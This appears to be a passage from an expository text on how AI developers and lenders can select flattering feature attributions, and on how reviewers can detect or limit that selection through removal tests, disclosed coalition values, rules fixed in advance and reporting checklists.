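A bank that has refused a loan has a reason to pick a flattering attribution, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. An engineer who uses attributions to find a fault in a model has no such reason. Bordt and colleagues call the bank's situation adversarial and the engineer's cooperative. They argue that explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in adversarial situations, because the provider can choose among many plausible ones and nobody can show that the chosen one is wrong.

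The provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. In one experiment, four methods explained the same prediction by the same income model. SHAP gave age a large contribution, while a counterfactual method gave capital gains the largest. In another, two models of diabetes progression agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, a classifier that was 96 percent accurate had SHAP values that were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

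Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the four methods measure different things, and say that this is their point. The Weber set supports their argument without this complication, because the assistant's developer can report anything from 11 to 78 percent for the system prompt without changing the model, the meaning of "absent" or the table of coalition values.

They go further and argue that access to the model makes the provider's explanation redundant. An examiner needs to query the model even to check that an explanation is related to the decision, and an examiner who can query the model can also test it for discrimination directly. Access to the source code and training data allows more tests, but still does not identify one correct explanation.

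One reply is that the objection applies to explanations the developer selects, and a reviewer can make the selection instead. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. Before running the assistant, a reviewer could fix the allocation rule, what "absent" means and how the input is divided. If this gave the system prompt its Shapley value of 0.40, the developer would not have chosen that number, though it still wouldn't be the prompt's one true share.

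A developer's attribution might also help the reviewer decide which inputs to delete first, for example when an assistant has retrieved 200 documents. But the developer could give the most damaging document a small share, so the reviewer should also delete some documents that the attribution ranks low.

None of this helps a rejected loan applicant who gets an explanation but no access to the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that wants to leave the provider no discretion would have to forbid black-box models for such decisions and require simpler ones. If the required model added up a number for each feature and absent features took fixed reference values, the choice of feature order would no longer affect the shares, but the lender could still choose the reference values. Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well interpretable models work when the parties have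 opposed interests.

Experienced reviewers may not solve the problem either. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, professional fraud analysts were not measurably more accurate than the other participants after adjusting for case difficulty. Accuracy depended far more on whether the model's risk score was right. Common technical measures of an attribution's quality also did not predict how clear people found it or how confident it made them.

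### Detecting a selected explanation

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor can detect a provider who selects among counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what changes would have reversed a decision. They distinguished three levels of auditor access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full procedure | the model, code, random seeds and ranking criterion that the provider states | whether the explanation ranks first under the stated criterion |
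| Part of the procedure | for example, the code without the seeds | whether the explanation is plausible under the stated method |
| Explanations only | the reported explanations | almost nothing |

In the experiments, the provider explains an income model's predictions and wants to avoid explanations that involve sex, relationship or marital status. The explanation method replaces some of a person's features with values from other people until the prediction changes. The provider runs it with ten random seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person, then reports one.

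With full access, an auditor can catch some false claims. When the provider claimed to have reported the candidate closest to the person's actual data, the auditor could recalculate the distances and find closer candidates. When the provider claimed to prefer candidates that changed the fewest features, many candidates tied, so the provider could often avoid the three sensitive features without contradicting the claim. The reported explanations met this criterion for all of the first 10 people but failed it for 8 of the first 100.

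An auditor looking for eight cases among 100 has a 42 percent chance of finding none of them in a random draw of 10, and would have to draw about 30 to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

Selected explanations do not always score worse on standard measures of quality, so an auditor cannot rely on those measures to detect them. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, averaging each run over 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, which counts as better. The method stops at the first set of changes that works, so excluding some features can keep it from making unnecessary changes.

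Reproducing an explanation is also weak evidence, because the provider may have tried other procedures and left them out of the report. The same applies to attributions, since a reviewer who recalculates the shares for an order still can't tell when the developer chose that order.

A reviewer who sees only the shares can detect almost nothing, and cannot tell whether the developer selected them. Any non-negative shares that add up to 0.90 are the correct Shapley values for some assistant whose inputs do not interact. In such an assistant, each coalition's probability is the sum of its members' shares.

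There is an exception if the provider has said what type of model it uses. Hinns and colleagues point out that a set of counterfactual explanations can be too complicated for the stated type. An attribution can also be inconsistent with that type. If a lender says that its model just adds up points for each feature, and absent features always take the same reference values, the attribution must give two applicants with the same income the same share for income.

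Selection is easier to investigate for attributions than for counterfactuals once the reviewer has the coalition values. There are usually far too many possible counterfactual explanations to list. For the assistant, sixteen coalition values determine the whole Weber set, so the reviewer can see exactly how favourable the developer's choice was. If the developer calculated the shares exactly from stored values, random variation can't explain a favourable result.

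A reviewer who has the coalition values for several outputs can test whether one fixed set of order probabilities could have produced all the reported attributions. In the earlier pair of outputs, one needs both D and U, and the other needs only one of them. Under any fixed order probabilities, D's shares of the two outputs add up to 0.90, so a developer who reports zero for D on both cannot have used the same probabilities each time.

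With more inputs, a reviewer can use linear programming to search for a single set of order probabilities that fits all the reports. The test detects nothing if every output under review needs both inputs, because the order "system prompt first" fits every report. A developer who reports honestly can also fail the test, because proportional rules use different order probabilities in different games. A developer who used such a rule should be able to name it, and the reviewer can then recalculate the shares.

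### Why membership of the Weber set does not show good faith

A reviewer could require every reported allocation to belong to the Weber set. In the running example, the reviewer would only need to check the total and whether each input's share falls within its allowed range. Delbianco and Tohmé show that, for larger convex games, one minimum-cut calculation, a standard procedure for networks, can determine whether an allocation belongs to the set.

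This check catches a developer who blames the timestamp or gives the system prompt a share of −0.60, but not one who searches the Weber set for the smallest possible share, because the result of that search is in the set. Membership in the set therefore doesn't show whether the developer chose the orders for good reasons or to avoid blame.

Membership in the Weber set supports a limited conclusion about the model. Each share is an average of marginal contributions, so a share of 0.10 for the system prompt means that the prompt adds at most 0.10 in some context and at least 0.10 in some context. The share puts no upper limit on what the prompt adds in other contexts, so a prompt with a share of zero could still add 0.90 when the user's message is present.

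An allocation outside the Weber set does not show bad faith. The SHAP summary of the phone-price model lay outside the set because it measured something different. A lender might prefer the Shapley value because it makes sex look unimportant, so reporting that value does not prove good faith.

### Testing the system prompt directly

Suppose the developer reports a share of 0.10 for the system prompt. The reviewer runs the assistant 100 times with all four inputs and 100 times without the system prompt, keeping the message, document and timestamp the same. We would expect about 90 harmful answers with the prompt and 20 without it. The probability of a harmful answer drops by about 0.70, with a standard error of 0.05, so 200 runs are enough to show that removing the prompt has a much larger effect than 0.10.

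Without its system prompt, the assistant would give the harmful answer about 20 times in 100 even if the developer had reported an allocation of 0.40 or 0.70 instead. The reviewer can conclude that deleting the system prompt would have prevented about 70 of every 90 harmful answers in this conversation. Deleting the user's message instead would have prevented about 80 of every 90. These two figures add up to more than 90, so the 70 is not the system prompt's share of the blame.

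The removal test can't detect the system prompt's influence when either input alone is enough to produce the harmful answer. Suppose the probability of that answer is 0.90 with the system prompt alone, with the user's message alone, and with both. Removing the prompt then leaves the probability at 0.90, which a developer could present as proof that the prompt played no part. The reviewer therefore also has to run the assistant with the system prompt alone.

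Even these two tests can miss an input that matters. Suppose the harmful answer needs the user's message and either the system prompt or the document. This is the three-party parliament again, with the message as the large party. The prompt has no effect alone, and removing it changes nothing because the message and document are still enough to produce the answer. The reviewer sees the prompt's effect only by adding it to the message when the document is absent.

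| How the harm arises | D alone adds | Removing D from the full set lowers the probability by | Adding D to U alone adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D and U are both needed | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D or U is enough | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| U is needed, with either D or R | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

To rule out any effect of the system prompt, the reviewer has to add it to every combination of the other inputs. When there are too many combinations to test, a good one to start with is the user's message alone, since many conversations involve no retrieved document.

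A reviewer who only tests deleting the whole system prompt can also miss a fault inside it. Suppose the probability of the harmful answer is 0.50 without the system prompt, one faulty sentence in the prompt raises it by 0.40, and a safety instruction lowers it by 0.40. Deleting the whole prompt then leaves the probability at 0.50, but deleting only the faulty sentence lowers it to 0.10. The reviewer should test individual instructions as well as the complete prompt.

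Ordinary users cannot run these tests because they can change their own message but not the system prompt, which the developer's software adds to every conversation. A reviewer needs to be able to run the same version of the model with any system prompt, or none, and to hold the retrieved document fixed. If the assistant searches again on every run, deleting the system prompt might change which document it finds, and the test would combine the effects of both changes.

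### A rule fixed in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that auditors should rely less on detecting selection afterwards and more on limiting the provider's choices beforehand. They recommend that providers declare their random seeds in advance or combine the results of many seeds. They also recommend that providers state how much computation they used, preferably as a number of model evaluations, because a time limit allows different amounts of computation on different hardware. For sectors such as banking, they recommend shared standards for the models, methods and ranking criteria.

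For attributions, such a standard would have to cover both the allocation rule and the choices made before it is applied. The reviewer or regulator should set it, because a developer who knows which failures are common could propose a favourable one.

The EU's technical standards could in principle do some of this. According to European Parliament Research, systems that conform to the standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

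A fixed rule would make attributions comparable across developers and stop developers from choosing a new order for each output. The reviewer would still need the removal test to find out what deleting the system prompt does, because a Shapley share of 0.45 could come from an output where deletion prevents all of the harm or none of it.

### Disclosure of the coalition values

If the developer discloses the coalition values, the reviewer can calculate the dividends, any allocation and the results of the tests above. The developer also has to disclose the exact text used in each run. Otherwise the reviewer might not notice if "without the system prompt" meant replacing it with an identical copy.

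A dishonest developer could falsify the values themselves. Reporting the probability for the message and document together as 0.80 instead of 0.20 would reduce the apparent effect of removing the system prompt from 0.70 to 0.10. A reviewer who reran two of the eight coalitions at random would have a 75 percent chance of missing the false one, so it is better to rerun the coalitions on which the conclusion depends. Twenty answers from that coalition would usually expose the falsehood, since about 4 would be harmful instead of the 16 that the developer's figure implies.

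With many inputs, there are too many coalitions to disclose every value. The developer can still disclose all the values used in the calculation, and the reviewer can name other coalitions to evaluate.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Delbianco and Tohmé report a range for each input, and a reviewer could ask developers to do the same. The developer can't narrow this range by picking an order, and its width shows how much the input's share can vary under the same coalition values. In a convex game, the reviewer can get both ends of the range from the single-input and removal tests.

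A developer who reports a range has to state which test produced each end. The system prompt's range is 0 to 0.90 both when the harm needs the prompt and the user's message together and when either is enough. But deleting the prompt prevents all the harm in the first case and none in the second. Writing "adds 0 alone, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.90" for the first case takes only a few more words and distinguishes it from the second.

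The reviewer should also require the range to cover the whole Weber set, because a developer who reported a narrower stability band could make a choice among attributions look like a precise measurement.

### What a reporting checklist would catch

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to make the results of studies that use attributions reproducible and interpretable. The checklist does not restrict the choice of method. The table shows how the developer could answer it truthfully while reporting that the system prompt accounts for 11 percent of the harmful output.

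| Checklist item | A truthful answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Model and output | the deployed assistant; the probability of the harmful answer |
| 2. Features | four inputs, each treated as a whole |
| 3. Reference | an empty prompt |
| 4. Value function | absent inputs deleted |
| 5. Coalition strategy | one order: system prompt, message, document, timestamp |
| 6. Axioms | efficiency, linearity and the null-input condition hold; symmetry does not |
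| 7. Approximation | 100 sampled answers per coalition, with stored values |
| 8. Sanity check | the shares change when the model's weights are randomised |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | removing the top-ranked input lowers the probability by 0.80 |
| 10. Known failure modes | readers may mistake the shares for the effects of deleting inputs |

An expert would learn a lot from these answers, especially from items 5 and 6, which show that the developer used a single order and gave up symmetry. But no item covers when the developer chose the order, which others they tried, or what the coalition values were.

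The faithfulness item even favours the developer here. One common measure removes the input with the largest share and records how far the output falls. The developer's attribution ranks the user's message first, and removing that message lowers the probability by 0.80. A critic's attribution that ranks the system prompt first would score 0.70. The measure does not show whether the developer has understated the system prompt's effect.

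For a safety review, the checklist needs additional items:

- the date on which the developer fixed the rule, and who chose it
- every other attribution the developer calculated for the same output
- the coalition values, with the exact inputs used
- the results of testing each input alone and removing it from the full set.

A reviewer can verify the last two items by running the model. The first needs an independent record, such as a copy of the rule that the developer sent the reviewer before testing began. The list of other attributions is the hardest to verify, because the developer can calculate another attribution from the stored values without running the model again.

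### Recalculation by the reviewer

A reviewer who runs the assistant independently doesn't have to trust the developer's coalition values. Testing all sixteen coalitions with 100 answers each takes 1,600 answers. Testing only the system prompt, both by itself and by removing it from the full input, takes 400 answers, or 300 if the empty prompt never produces harm. Neither test requires access to the model's weights or training data.

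Bordt and colleagues warn that even an examiner with full access may lack the staff and resources to investigate a system that a large team built. This makes it much harder to find every fault in a model. It matters less for a single harmful output, because the reviewer already has the conversation and can ask a specific question about it.

Recalculation also guards against a critic who picks the order that gives the system prompt 78 percent. The reviewer should also require the critic to name the order and disclose the coalition values. If the critic claims that the developer's instructions caused most of the harm, the reviewer can check this claim against the effects of adding the system prompt to an empty input and removing it from the full input.
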